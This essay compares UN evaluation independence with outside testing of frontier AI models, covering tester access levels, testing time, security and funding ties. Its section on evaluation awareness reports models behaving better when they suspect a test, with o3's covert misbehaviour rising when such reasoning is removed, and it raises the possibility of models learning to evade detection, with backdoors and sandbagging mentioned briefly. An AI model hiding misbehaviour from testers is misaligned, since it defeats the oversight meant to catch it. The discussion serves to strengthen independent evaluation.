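*The politics of evaluation in international organizations* (Eckhard and Jankauskas, 2019) used the inspectors' data to assess whether member states or the administration (the chief executive and staff) were better placed to influence evaluations in each of the 24 organisations. It assigned four resources to one side or the other: power over the agenda, control of staff and budget, early access to results, and informal access to the evaluators. The administration held most of these resources in 14 organisations, and it controlled the agenda in 15 and the budget in 20. Member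 states held all four at UNDP and the UN Population Fund, while the administration was strongest at the UN refugee agency, UNRWA, the UN's AIDS programme and the International Maritime Organization.

These measures are rather crude. For example, Eckhard and Jankauskas assume that member states have better access to the evaluators wherever the evaluation office is a standalone unit. They also stress that they measured only the potential for influence, and a chief executive who could soften a report may never do so.

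UNEG's preferred remedy, putting the evaluation office under the governing body, protects it from managers but gives member states more opportunity to pressure it. A government might want praise for a programme it has championed, or criticism that would justify cutting its contribution. One of the 53 criteria in Spilsbury and colleagues' framework covers undue influence by member states.

### Do separate offices write harsher reports?

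Most UN evaluations don't end in a score, which makes it hard to compare hundreds of them. *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations* (Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner, 2023) compares their tone instead. The researchers collected 1,082 reports that nine UN bodies published between 2012 and 2020. A language model classified nearly a million sentences as positive, negative or neutral about the work under evaluation, with 89% accuracy. The researchers then calculated what share of the non-neutral sentences was positive. They concentrated on executive summaries because officials and diplomats had told them that policymakers usually can't read the whole report.

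Summaries of evaluations commissioned by an operating unit, such as a country office, were 55% positive on average, compared with 46% for those commissioned by the central evaluation office. The gap stayed at nine percentage points when the researchers compared reports within the same organisation and allowed for the year. That amounts to five or six more favourable sentences in a typical summary of about 60. The gap shrank to about five points when they instead allowed for the type of activity and for the organisation's size, autonomy and general performance. It was also about five points in the main text of the reports, which fewer people read.

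Eckhard and colleagues call this difference a bias, but they can't quite show that it is one, because they had no separate measure of how well the programmes had done. Country offices may put their more successful projects forward for evaluation, which Norm 4's rule on the agenda is supposed to prevent. Or central offices may seek out troubled ones, in which case reports from the two kinds of office would differ in tone for a good reason. The controls for type of activity deal with part of this worry, since a single project is easier to get right than a global strategy, but they don't account for differences in quality between projects of the same type.

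The same researchers tested whether it matters who controls the evaluation office's budget, agenda and choice of head. They read the evaluation policies in force in 2020 and found that member states had predominant control in eight UN bodies, the administration had it in another eight, and neither had it in five. These counts aren't directly comparable with those for 2014 because the measures differ, but some agencies had evidently changed. For instance, the inspectors' study listed UNICEF among the bodies with limited independence in reporting, and by 2020 its member states had predominant control.

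Eckhard and colleagues took the three organisations in each of these groups that had published the most reports. Summaries were 54% positive where the administration was in control and 51% positive where member states were, but the difference disappeared in the statistical analysis. They had also expected the most positive reports to come from operating units in organisations under administrative control, but found no robust support for that.

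This result is evidence against letting the governing body control the evaluation office, but I would not call it a refutation.

With only three organisations in each group, the estimate is imprecise and could hide a real difference of several points. The sample also favours organisations that publish a lot. If a chief executive's control mainly stops reports from being published, a study of published reports will miss that effect.

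### Pressure from whoever hires the evaluator

Surveys of evaluators help explain why the commissioning unit might matter so much, though none covers the UN specifically. Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, and 37% replied. Of these, 42% said they had been pressured to misrepresent their findings, 70% of those more than once. Usually somebody wanted the results to look better than the evaluator thought they were.

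People who have faced pressure may be more likely to answer such a survey. But even if none of those who didn't respond had, roughly one in six people in the whole sample would have faced pressure.

Most evaluators who came under pressure apparently resisted it. Respondents thought the pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16% of the episodes, and Morris and Clark conclude that evaluators handle most incidents reasonably well. The true figure may be higher, since the reported one relies on evaluators admitting, to themselves as well as to the researchers, that they gave in.

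Pleger and Sager (2016), in *Die Beeinflussung in der Evaluationstätigkeit in der Schweiz*, surveyed the 473 members of Switzerland's national evaluation society, and 33% responded. Of the 123 evaluators who answered the question about pressure, 61 had experienced it. Clients most often wanted them to reword individual judgments in the report, and least often wanted the results to look worse. *Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016), an English summary of the same survey, reports that 60% had received requests to distort the content of their results, presumably 60% of those who had faced pressure, since only half of the evaluators had. Pressure was more common in evaluations of finished work than in those meant to improve a programme or assess it beforehand.

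Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016) compares these two surveys with others from Britain and Germany. In all four countries, pressure came most often from the person who hired the evaluator. In a decentralized UN evaluation, that person works for the unit being evaluated. This makes it more likely that pressure explains at least some of the extra praise in those reports, although the surveyed evaluators worked under different rules and mostly for national clients.

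The Swiss evaluators also said that clients seldom make outright demands. More often, clients pressure evaluators by expressing wishes, mentioning how another evaluator would have done the work, or spending weeks polishing a questionnaire until the evaluation runs late. Some decide whom the evaluator may interview. An evaluation office that records undue influence only in flagrant cases will miss most of this pressure, so a high score on the UN self-assessment is weak evidence that evaluators work without interference.

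Swiss federal contract terms allow a client to prevent publication, and one of the evaluators thought that such clients have less reason to interfere with the findings because they can withhold the report instead. If that is right, UNEG's rule that the head of evaluation may publish directly could increase the pressure on evaluators while they write. The rule is still worth having, because people can't use a report they can't read to hold anyone to account, but it works better when evaluators are also protected from interference during drafting.

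### Independence without isolation

Some critics think separation does more harm than good. Evaluators who keep their distance may misunderstand the programme, programme staff may stop confiding in them, and managers may ignore a report from people they barely know. Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas also worried that evaluators could become isolated, and they found that most organisations made little use of their evaluations, which seems to support the critics.

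The evidence that separation is the main reason managers ignore evaluations is weak. The organisations with the best evaluation functions reached an average level of use, while most of the others were low. If separation were the main reason, one would expect the more independent offices to do worse. The comparison can't settle the question, however, because the inspectors counted use when they rated each function. They blamed low use mainly on an emphasis on accountability at the expense of learning, and noted that development organisations outside the UN have the same problem. Separation also didn't seem to deprive evaluators of much information, since access was one of the areas where the inspectors saw progress.

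UNEG replies to the critics that an evaluation office can be independent without being isolated. Spilsbury and colleagues list "independence but not isolation" among the signs of a sound evaluation function, meaning that the office deals with the rest of the organisation through clearly defined processes at every stage of an evaluation. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) also defends contact, on the grounds that evaluators make mistakes and so should be open to feedback and not treat every request for a change as an attack on their independence.

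It is difficult to tell a correction from an attempt to distort the report. One Swiss evaluator described a grey zone between constructive dialogue and influence, and doubted that anyone working under contract can be absolutely independent. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023), in *Don’t you forget about me*, sort such cases by asking whether the client knows what they are doing, whether the change would make the evaluation worse, and whether it would violate scientific standards. They consider the influence more destructive the more often the answer is yes.

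A country director might read a draft and point out that the agency built 40 clinics, not 30. The evaluator should accept that correction once the records confirm it. If the same director wants to cut a paragraph about clinics that have no nurses, because donors will read it, the answer to all three questions is yes. Many real requests fall between these two. The director might say, for instance, that the paragraph is unfair because the government had promised to supply the nurses. That may be useful context or an excuse, and an evaluator who knows nothing about the programme will find it hard to tell which.

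Schmidli and colleagues also surveyed American clients about their own conduct. Clients with more experience and better knowledge of evaluation standards were more likely to exert constructive influence, while those dissatisfied with an evaluation made more attempts at influence that could be destructive. The researchers sent more than 56,000 invitations and got 62 usable cases, so these findings are only suggestive. They fit the views of the Swiss evaluators, about half of whom thought better mutual understanding with the client would have helped prevent the pressure they experienced. Many attributed the pressure to clients' ignorance of evaluation methods. Morris and Clark's respondents, however, believed that in nearly 40% of the episodes the person knew they were asking for misrepresentation.

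A written record is probably the best way to keep managers and evaluators in contact while limiting the harm. Spilsbury and colleagues' list of controls for impartiality has an audit trail that includes all comments and suggestions on draft reports. Someone who later doubts the report can then see what managers wanted to change and how the evaluators responded. An audit trail won't capture hints dropped in conversation, but it makes the more blatant requests riskier.

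### Rules that still rest on argument

The evidence is strongest for preventing a unit from choosing its own evaluator. Both the surveys and the analysis of UN reports support this, yet UNEG's norms are loosest on this point because they let programme units commission evaluations of their own work. The one direct test of whether the central office should report to the governing body or to the chief executive was too small to settle the question, which still rests largely on argument.

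None of these researchers tested whether limiting heads of evaluation to a single term makes them bolder, or whether banning them from returning to the agency helps. The surveys make both rules more plausible, because a chief executive who can renew a contract or offer another post can influence a head of evaluation in much the same way that a client can influence a consultant. Norm 5's exclusion of people who managed the programme, or soon will, also rests on common sense about how people judge their own work. The requirement that management reply in public rests on common sense too, and testing it would involve checking whether managers who have to reply change more than those who don't.

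The effect of evaluation rules is hard to measure because UN agencies choose their own. No one has assigned the rules at random, as an experiment in India did with how pollution auditors were chosen and paid. UNDP's recent switch to a single term for its evaluation director allows a modest test. Researchers could use the method of Eckhard and colleagues to compare the tone of the office's reports before and after the change, and see whether directors become more critical once they no longer need their contract renewed.

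## What access do AI testers get, and what do they give for it?

The analogy between UN evaluation and AI testing first fails on access to information. UNEG's Norm 4 ties independence to free access, and a UN evaluator who can't get a file can appeal to the chief executive or the governing body. An AI tester usually has access only because the developer consented. If OpenAI declined to show METR a model before release, METR would have nobody to appeal to, and OpenAI could launch the model anyway.

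According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), developers largely decide what testers assess, who does the work, who pays for it, what the public learns and how to interpret the results, because they hold the data, logs and models that a test needs. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. This is accurate before release for closed models, which people can use only through the developer, although new laws may narrow the developer's discretion. It is overstated for models that anyone can download, some of which METR has tested without their developers' involvement.

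### Three levels of access

A developer that consents to outside testing may give testers a lot of access or very little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) presents a taxonomy that separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, then combines them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The taxonomy is meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits the developers who sign it to giving outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice.

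At AL1, testers have black-box access, meaning they send prompts and read the answers. They also see the raw chain of thought, can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, and get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. The developer tells them the model's standing instructions, the dangerous topics in its training data and how its safeguards work. With this access, a competent tester can find obvious weaknesses and can often tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it refused or because it lacked the ability.

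Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and their results depend heavily on how well they choose them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while an attacker with a script can keep asking. Black-box methods are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

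AL2 adds grey-box access, a partial view inside the model. Testers can see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each fragment of text, so they could estimate the chance of that dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. This can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so testers get a better idea of what a determined attacker could get from the model. The developer also describes its own test methods in detail.

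White-box access (AL3) lets testers see and alter the model's activations, its internal numerical states while processing text. Testers also receive the developer's full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. They can look for internal signs that a model is lying or holding back when its output seems harmless, and attack it in ways that prompts don't allow. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results. In January 2026, however, they knew of no outside tester who had tried it on a closed model, so the evidence for its value came mainly from open models.

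The EU Code recognises three standards of appropriate access: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code. They think AL1 may suit a minor update, AL2 a model with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 a model so much more capable that the decision to release it depends on the tests. This is their reading of the Code, and they warn that meeting the first or second standard may not be enough to comply. They also infer best practice partly from the access developers already allow, so the minimum could fall if developers allowed less access.

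### How long do testers get?

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. They found no developer that had given outside testers more than that, and many gave less. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. For its report of 1 September 2026 on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days with the model and could see its reasoning. It also had ten business days with Opus 5.5. That is better than a week but only half the Code's figure, though it isn't necessarily a breach, since a developer may use other tests to meet the Code.

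In one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and try basic attacks. They usually can't design a new test, build software that helps the model perform at its best, or repeat a run that failed. A longer testing period means the developer has to supervise the testers for longer and perhaps delay a launch. The model may also change so much in a month that the tester studies a version nobody will use.

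The taxonomy is inconsistent about time. It sets a minimum of 20 business days for AL1 but describes AL1 testers as too rushed to rerun their tests, which 20 days should allow. That description fits the shorter windows testers actually get.

Testers' own reports show the effect of these limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a minimal set of tasks, including 38 of its hardest software tasks, to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish an upper bound. This is a serious gap if a developer wants to argue that its model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend and a little information from Anthropic. More days with the model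 would not have been enough to solve the problem, because METR also needed harder tasks.

Testers can also lack information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain and referred readers to a separate assessment that drew on much more internal information.

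Better access lets testers ask better questions, but that assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that it doesn't guarantee answers. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain.

A developer can partly make up for a short testing period by giving testers more access and information. Log-probabilities, for example, let testers make precise estimates from fewer samples, and good documentation saves them from having to work out the basics. But testers can't read thousands of pages of internal results in a week, and even complete documentation may not help them find a backdoor if they can't look inside the model.

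### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well for that reason. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluation awareness makes black-box tests for deception increasingly unreliable.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers removed passages from the model's reasoning in which it speculated about being tested, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Based on the first comparison, a test could understate o3's misbehaviour by nearly half if the model recognised that it was being tested. Testers with ordinary black-box access could not have run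 this experiment, because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

Testers who read a model's chain of thought can tell that it suspects a test only if it writes the suspicion down. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. A newer method, which translates activations into sentences, found unspoken awareness 16% of the time. These figures are rough, because methods that read activations may count a prompt that only looks artificial to the model as one it suspects is a test. They still suggest that testers who see only what the model writes will miss most cases.

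GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine whether this has happened, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

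Apollo Research asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. It also proposes parity, meaning that outside testers should get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used to test the model, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo specialises in detecting deception, so it would benefit from these changes, but parity is a sensible rule because it puts the burden of proof on the developer and adapts as methods improve. It would also bring testers' access closer to that of UN evaluators, who are supposed to see the files that managers see.

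### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Attackers also target testers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March 2026 and ran up substantial usage. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

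Information can leak even without an attacker. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester can use log-probabilities to infer details of a model's size and design. A tester who works with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

With Google's support, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on the problem. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report its results in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. They sort the dangers into seven categories, such as model theft, jailbreaks and access that stays open after the test ends, and rate how much each kind of access contributes to each danger.

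Every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send prompts might use the model's answers to train a copy of it. Access that lets the tester change the model's internals is the riskiest, since an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Hurel and colleagues present these risk ratings as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of their real examples didn't involve testers.

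They answer the security objection with controls that fit each risk instead of blanket restrictions. A tester could study a model's weights in a sealed computing environment that blocks exports. The tester's credentials would expire automatically, and its contract would require it to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. The developer would handle most of the technical controls, and the two sides would share most of the others. This seems right in principle, and Charnock and colleagues similarly think developers could offer AL2 now with existing safeguards. The tools for AL3 are less mature, and secure environments still don't handle very large computations well.

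Charnock and colleagues think AL2, which includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks, whereas Hurel and colleagues place fine-tuning in their riskiest kind of access. This apparent disagreement probably depends on how the access is set up. A tester who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers can't alter the model that customers will use, though the copy may still help someone who steals the tester's credentials.

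Some of the taskforce's recommended controls would reduce testers' independence. It recommends letting the developer review patterns in a tester's queries and approve access case by case on a need-to-know basis. Reviewing queries could show the developer what a test measures before the tester has finished, and case-by-case approval lets the developer refuse an awkward request on security grounds. The first problem could be addressed by having a custodian outside the company hold the query logs and open them only after an alarm. Case-by-case approval is harder to fix because someone has to judge whether the tester really needs the access.

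### What each side gains

Giving access takes developers' time and exposes them to risk, so they presumably expect something in return. Testers bring expertise that the company may lack, and they may find a flaw while there is still time to fix it, as UK AISI did with its jailbreak for GPT-5.5. They also provide credibility, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is fairly open about this. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, so it lets outsiders examine the confidential material and report their conclusions.

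Testers get early access to models they could not otherwise study, and their usage is free. METR uses access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for evaluations, research and engineering. Testers also gain standing, because people listen to an organisation that has seen the newest models. In September 2026, for instance, METR's president submitted written testimony on AI agent incidents to the US Senate, according to METR's list of updates.

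This exchange can benefit both sides and the public, but it makes the tester dependent on the company it is judging. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational dependence must have a narrow meaning here, because in the ordinary sense a tester of unreleased Claude models depends on Anthropic for every test.

### When is an unwelcome finding worth publishing?

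A simple model makes the resulting pressure easier to see. Let *R* be what a tester gains by publishing a finding that the developer dislikes, including the benefit to the public and to its own reputation for candour. Let *V* be the value of future access, and *q* the chance that publishing will cost the tester that access. The tester publishes if

*R* > *q* × *V*.

Suppose continued access is worth 100 to the tester (*V*) and publishing is worth 20 (*R*), in the same units. If the tester thinks publishing carries a 10% chance of losing access, the expected loss is 10, so it publishes. At 30% the expected loss is 30, so it keeps quiet or softens the wording. The break-even chance is *R*/*V*, or 20%.

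An alarming discovery might have an *R* of 80, and the tester would publish it unless doing so would almost certainly end its access. The tester is therefore mostly under pressure to omit middling findings, such as a safeguard somewhat weaker than the developer claims. These are probably also the most common kind, and readers would struggle to notice if a report left one out.

This can happen even if the tester isn't selfish and the developer doesn't threaten anyone. The tester may value future access because it hopes to catch a more dangerous model next year, which is a respectable reason to stay on good terms with the developer. It may also act on a guess that the developer would otherwise reply more slowly or allow a shorter testing window next time, either of which would be a partial loss of access.

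Deeper access can make testers less willing to publish. If it doubles *V* to 200, the break-even point falls to 10%. A tester who sees a 15% chance of losing access would have published before, when the expected loss was 15, but would not now that it is 30. Developers who grant more access, including employee-like access, should therefore also make it harder to take away.

Nobody has measured these quantities, but METR's recent dealings with Anthropic suggest that *q* can be low. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic kept giving METR models to test, and in October it began giving METR much deeper access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe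 from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is good evidence about one developer and one tester. METR is well known, and a company that dropped it after a critical review would attract attention. A small tester might disappear from the next system card without anyone asking why. The public also sees only the findings that testers chose to publish, so it can't tell how often testers withheld a finding because publishing it seemed too risky.

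UN rules leave *V* high, because an evaluator without files can't do much, and are meant to bring *q* close to zero. UNDP has guarantees on data, budget and the director's job, so a director who criticises the energy programme this year should still get the health programme's files next year. If *q* is 1% and *V* is 100, even a minor finding with an *R* of 2 is worth publishing.

These rules protect the central office much better than they protect a consultant whom a country office has hired and might not hire again. An AI tester is in much the same position as that consultant. Reports that UN operating units commission have a more favourable tone, as the model would predict, although differences between the programmes may explain some of this.

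### Control of the test and control of the infrastructure

Adan and colleagues analyse this kind of dependence with a framework of power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority, which is control over what a test measures and how to interpret the results, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, money and models the test needs. Access concerns the terms on which testers get these resources, such as how long they last and whether they come with limits on publication. Adequacy is whether the arrangement allows a rigorous test suited to the setting where people will use the system. Testers are independent if they can choose their targets, publish freely, continue from one model to the next and attack a system hard without risking their access.

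The researchers applied the framework to twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. In some, African researchers contributed labour or data to tests that others controlled. In others, they designed the tests but could not run or sustain them without someone else's infrastructure. In a third group, they led the design and had at least partial control of the infrastructure, but lacked the resources to expand or continue.

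Three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes had a similar division of work. Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud and phishing for one test and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show that it ran any models. The institutes that led each test ran the models.

Across the cases, testers who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The framework's definition of independence makes this result likely, because it includes being able to continue testing without risking one's access. A project that relied on someone else's infrastructure would nearly always fall short. The sample is also small, and the researchers worked from documents about projects that mostly had little to do with unreleased frontier models. The result is therefore better treated as a description of a common problem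 than as proof of a general rule.

The framework describes pre-release testing fairly well. For Opus 5.5, METR chose the five tasks, while Anthropic controlled the model and the ten-day testing period. In the framework's terms, METR had design authority but did not control the most important piece of infrastructure.

Testers could escape this position without owning the model. Adan and colleagues count infrastructure as under a tester's control if the tester directs it for the funded period and the provider can't withdraw it at will. By that test, they treat a philanthropic grant as the tester's own resource, but free credits from a technology company as only partly the tester's own. UNDP's evaluation office doesn't own UNDP's programmes, but it has a right to see them that the managers can't revoke. A contract could give a tester a similar right.

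### Securing access without owning the model

The most practical remedy is to agree on the terms before testing starts. A contract could specify the model version, level of access, number of days and documents. It could also list the reasons for which the developer may end the arrangement, which would not include an unwelcome finding. Apollo's parity rule would cover methods that nobody had thought of when the parties signed. A standard contract would also save time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that shared standards would reduce negotiation.

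A contract for a single test does little to ease a tester's fear of losing the next one, so it should cover several models. Suppose the tester's *V* of 100 is spread evenly over the developer's next five models. If the contract guarantees access to three of them, only 40 remains at risk. With a 30% chance of losing that, the expected loss from publishing falls from 30 to 12, and the tester would now publish a finding with an *R* of 20. The developer would give up some flexibility, but a company that wants credible tests should be willing to do so.

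The parties will still disagree about what the contract requires, especially when the developer cites security. In the UN, the chief executive can settle such a dispute. AI testers would need an arbitrator whom both sides accept and whom the developer trusts with confidential material. The taskforce's framework would help, because the developer would have to say which risk it feared from which kind of access, and why the recommended controls weren't enough. Kalkar and colleagues describe adjudication bodies for AI evaluation as nascent, so someone would have to build most of this arbitration system from scratch.

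A dispute that takes a month to settle would be useless in a ten-day test. The arbitrator could rule within two or three days, or stop the clock so that the tester gets the lost time back. A tester who complains might also not get another contract, which would put the same pressure on complaints that the model describes for findings. An arbitrator whose authority comes from a contract can't help a tester whom the developer never invited, who would need a legal right of access.

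The third remedy is for testers to treat "insufficient evidence" as a finding and state it in the first lines of a report, which requires no new institution. METR already comes close to this when it reports that it couldn't find an upper bound for Mythos 5, or that none of its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was robust. A developer gains less by restricting access if it knows that a tester will publish such a finding, because it can no longer expect a limited test to produce a reassuring report.

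Hurried readers may take this finding to mean that the tester found nothing wrong, and a developer can launch the model regardless. A tester who has found something bad but doesn't want to offend the developer may also be tempted to report it, because "we couldn't tell" is easier for a developer to accept than "this safeguard doesn't work". Testers can limit both problems by stating exactly what they asked for, what they received and which question the missing access would have helped to answer. A reader could then see, for example, that a tester had requested 20 days and access to activations to check for sandbagging, but had received 10 days and a chat interface.

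## Which ties of money and career bind testers to developers?

Even when a contract protects a tester's access, the tester's income and its staff's next jobs can still depend on the developer. UN evaluation offices also have a financial tie, because their money comes from the agency they evaluate. UNEG addresses this with an earmarked budget that the head of evaluation controls, so that a bureau that dislikes one report can't cut funding for the next evaluation. AI testers have no such budget and raise their own money, and some ways of doing so give developers much more influence than others.

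### Who pays for the testing?

METR relies mainly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

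According to METR's *Why donate?*, support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. A tester with 20 equal donors keeps 95% of its budget if one leaves, while a tester that earns half its income from one developer has a strong reason not to upset it. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees leaves a gap, since a former employee or an outside investor may own just as many of a developer's shares.

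METR also uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies it assesses. Tokens for a developer's own evaluation are hardly a gift, because the test can't happen without them. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to pay for those. Suppose a tester with a budget of $30 million uses $3 million worth of free tokens a year, a third of them from one developer. That developer is in effect contributing $1 million, or about 3% of the budget. This seems too little to buy a favourable report, though it might make the tester a bit more reluctant to lose the relationship. METR's disclosure doesn't include the value of the free tokens. Publishing that value for each company, at list prices, would let readers judge how much the tie matters.

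Other nonprofits combine grants with some payment from developers. SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of a test. A tester that only recovers its costs may still need the next contract to keep its staff. Large grants make that dependence less likely, and METR isn't the only group to receive them. The AI safety research organisation FAR.AI announced commitments of more than $30 million for 2025 from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

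Commercial firms have stronger reasons to please a developer. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with the consulting company Accenture in 2026 to spin out a full-service evaluation practice. They cite this as a case of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. In December 2025, the two companies had already announced a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture expected to more than double its work with AI and data partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026).

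Accenture took in $18 billion in a single quarter, so it does not need Anthropic's evaluation fees and may well satisfy Anthropic's rule that evaluators must not depend on the company financially. The bigger problem is that Accenture makes money by helping other companies use Claude, and a damning report on a Claude model would hurt that business. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

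Accenture could put its evaluators in a separate unit with their own budget and reporting line, as UN agencies do. This would help, but the unit would still answer to Accenture's board, which would profit when Claude sells well. A UN evaluation office can instead report to member states, which don't profit when a programme looks good.

### The FrontierMath case

Readers can at least discount a report if they know who paid for it. They couldn't do this with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this. The arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced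 its o3 model's score on the benchmark.

Sarma and colleagues present no evidence that OpenAI used the solutions to raise o3's score. But a reader who knew about the access would reasonably want a second test on problems OpenAI had never seen. Some of the mathematicians might also have declined to write problems if they had known that a developer was paying for the benchmark and could read it.

It can be acceptable for developers to fund a benchmark. Hard problems cost money to write, and OpenAI had an obvious use for them. The funding would have mattered much less if Epoch AI had disclosed it at the start and kept a good share of the problems to itself. Epoch AI's *Support us* page now lists funders, with dates and usually amounts, down to a grant of $80,000. The list includes money from Schmidt Sciences for a pilot of a later FrontierMath project.

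FrontierMath was a public benchmark, not a pre-release safety test, so it shows that an undisclosed tie can exist in this field but not how common such ties are. Sarma and colleagues want clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties. They also cite research in which third-party evaluations often gave substantially lower scores than developers had reported, though the developers' unusual prompting methods may explain part of that gap.

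### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the plant and the regulator. The rules looked fairly strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

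Everyone involved thought the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants in the study paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half into a treatment group and left the rest under the old system. In the treatment group they made four changes:

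- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

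Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the control group, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under the old system. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of control plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

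Changing how auditors got work and pay greatly reduced false reporting. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. They still did so sometimes, and 39% of their particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

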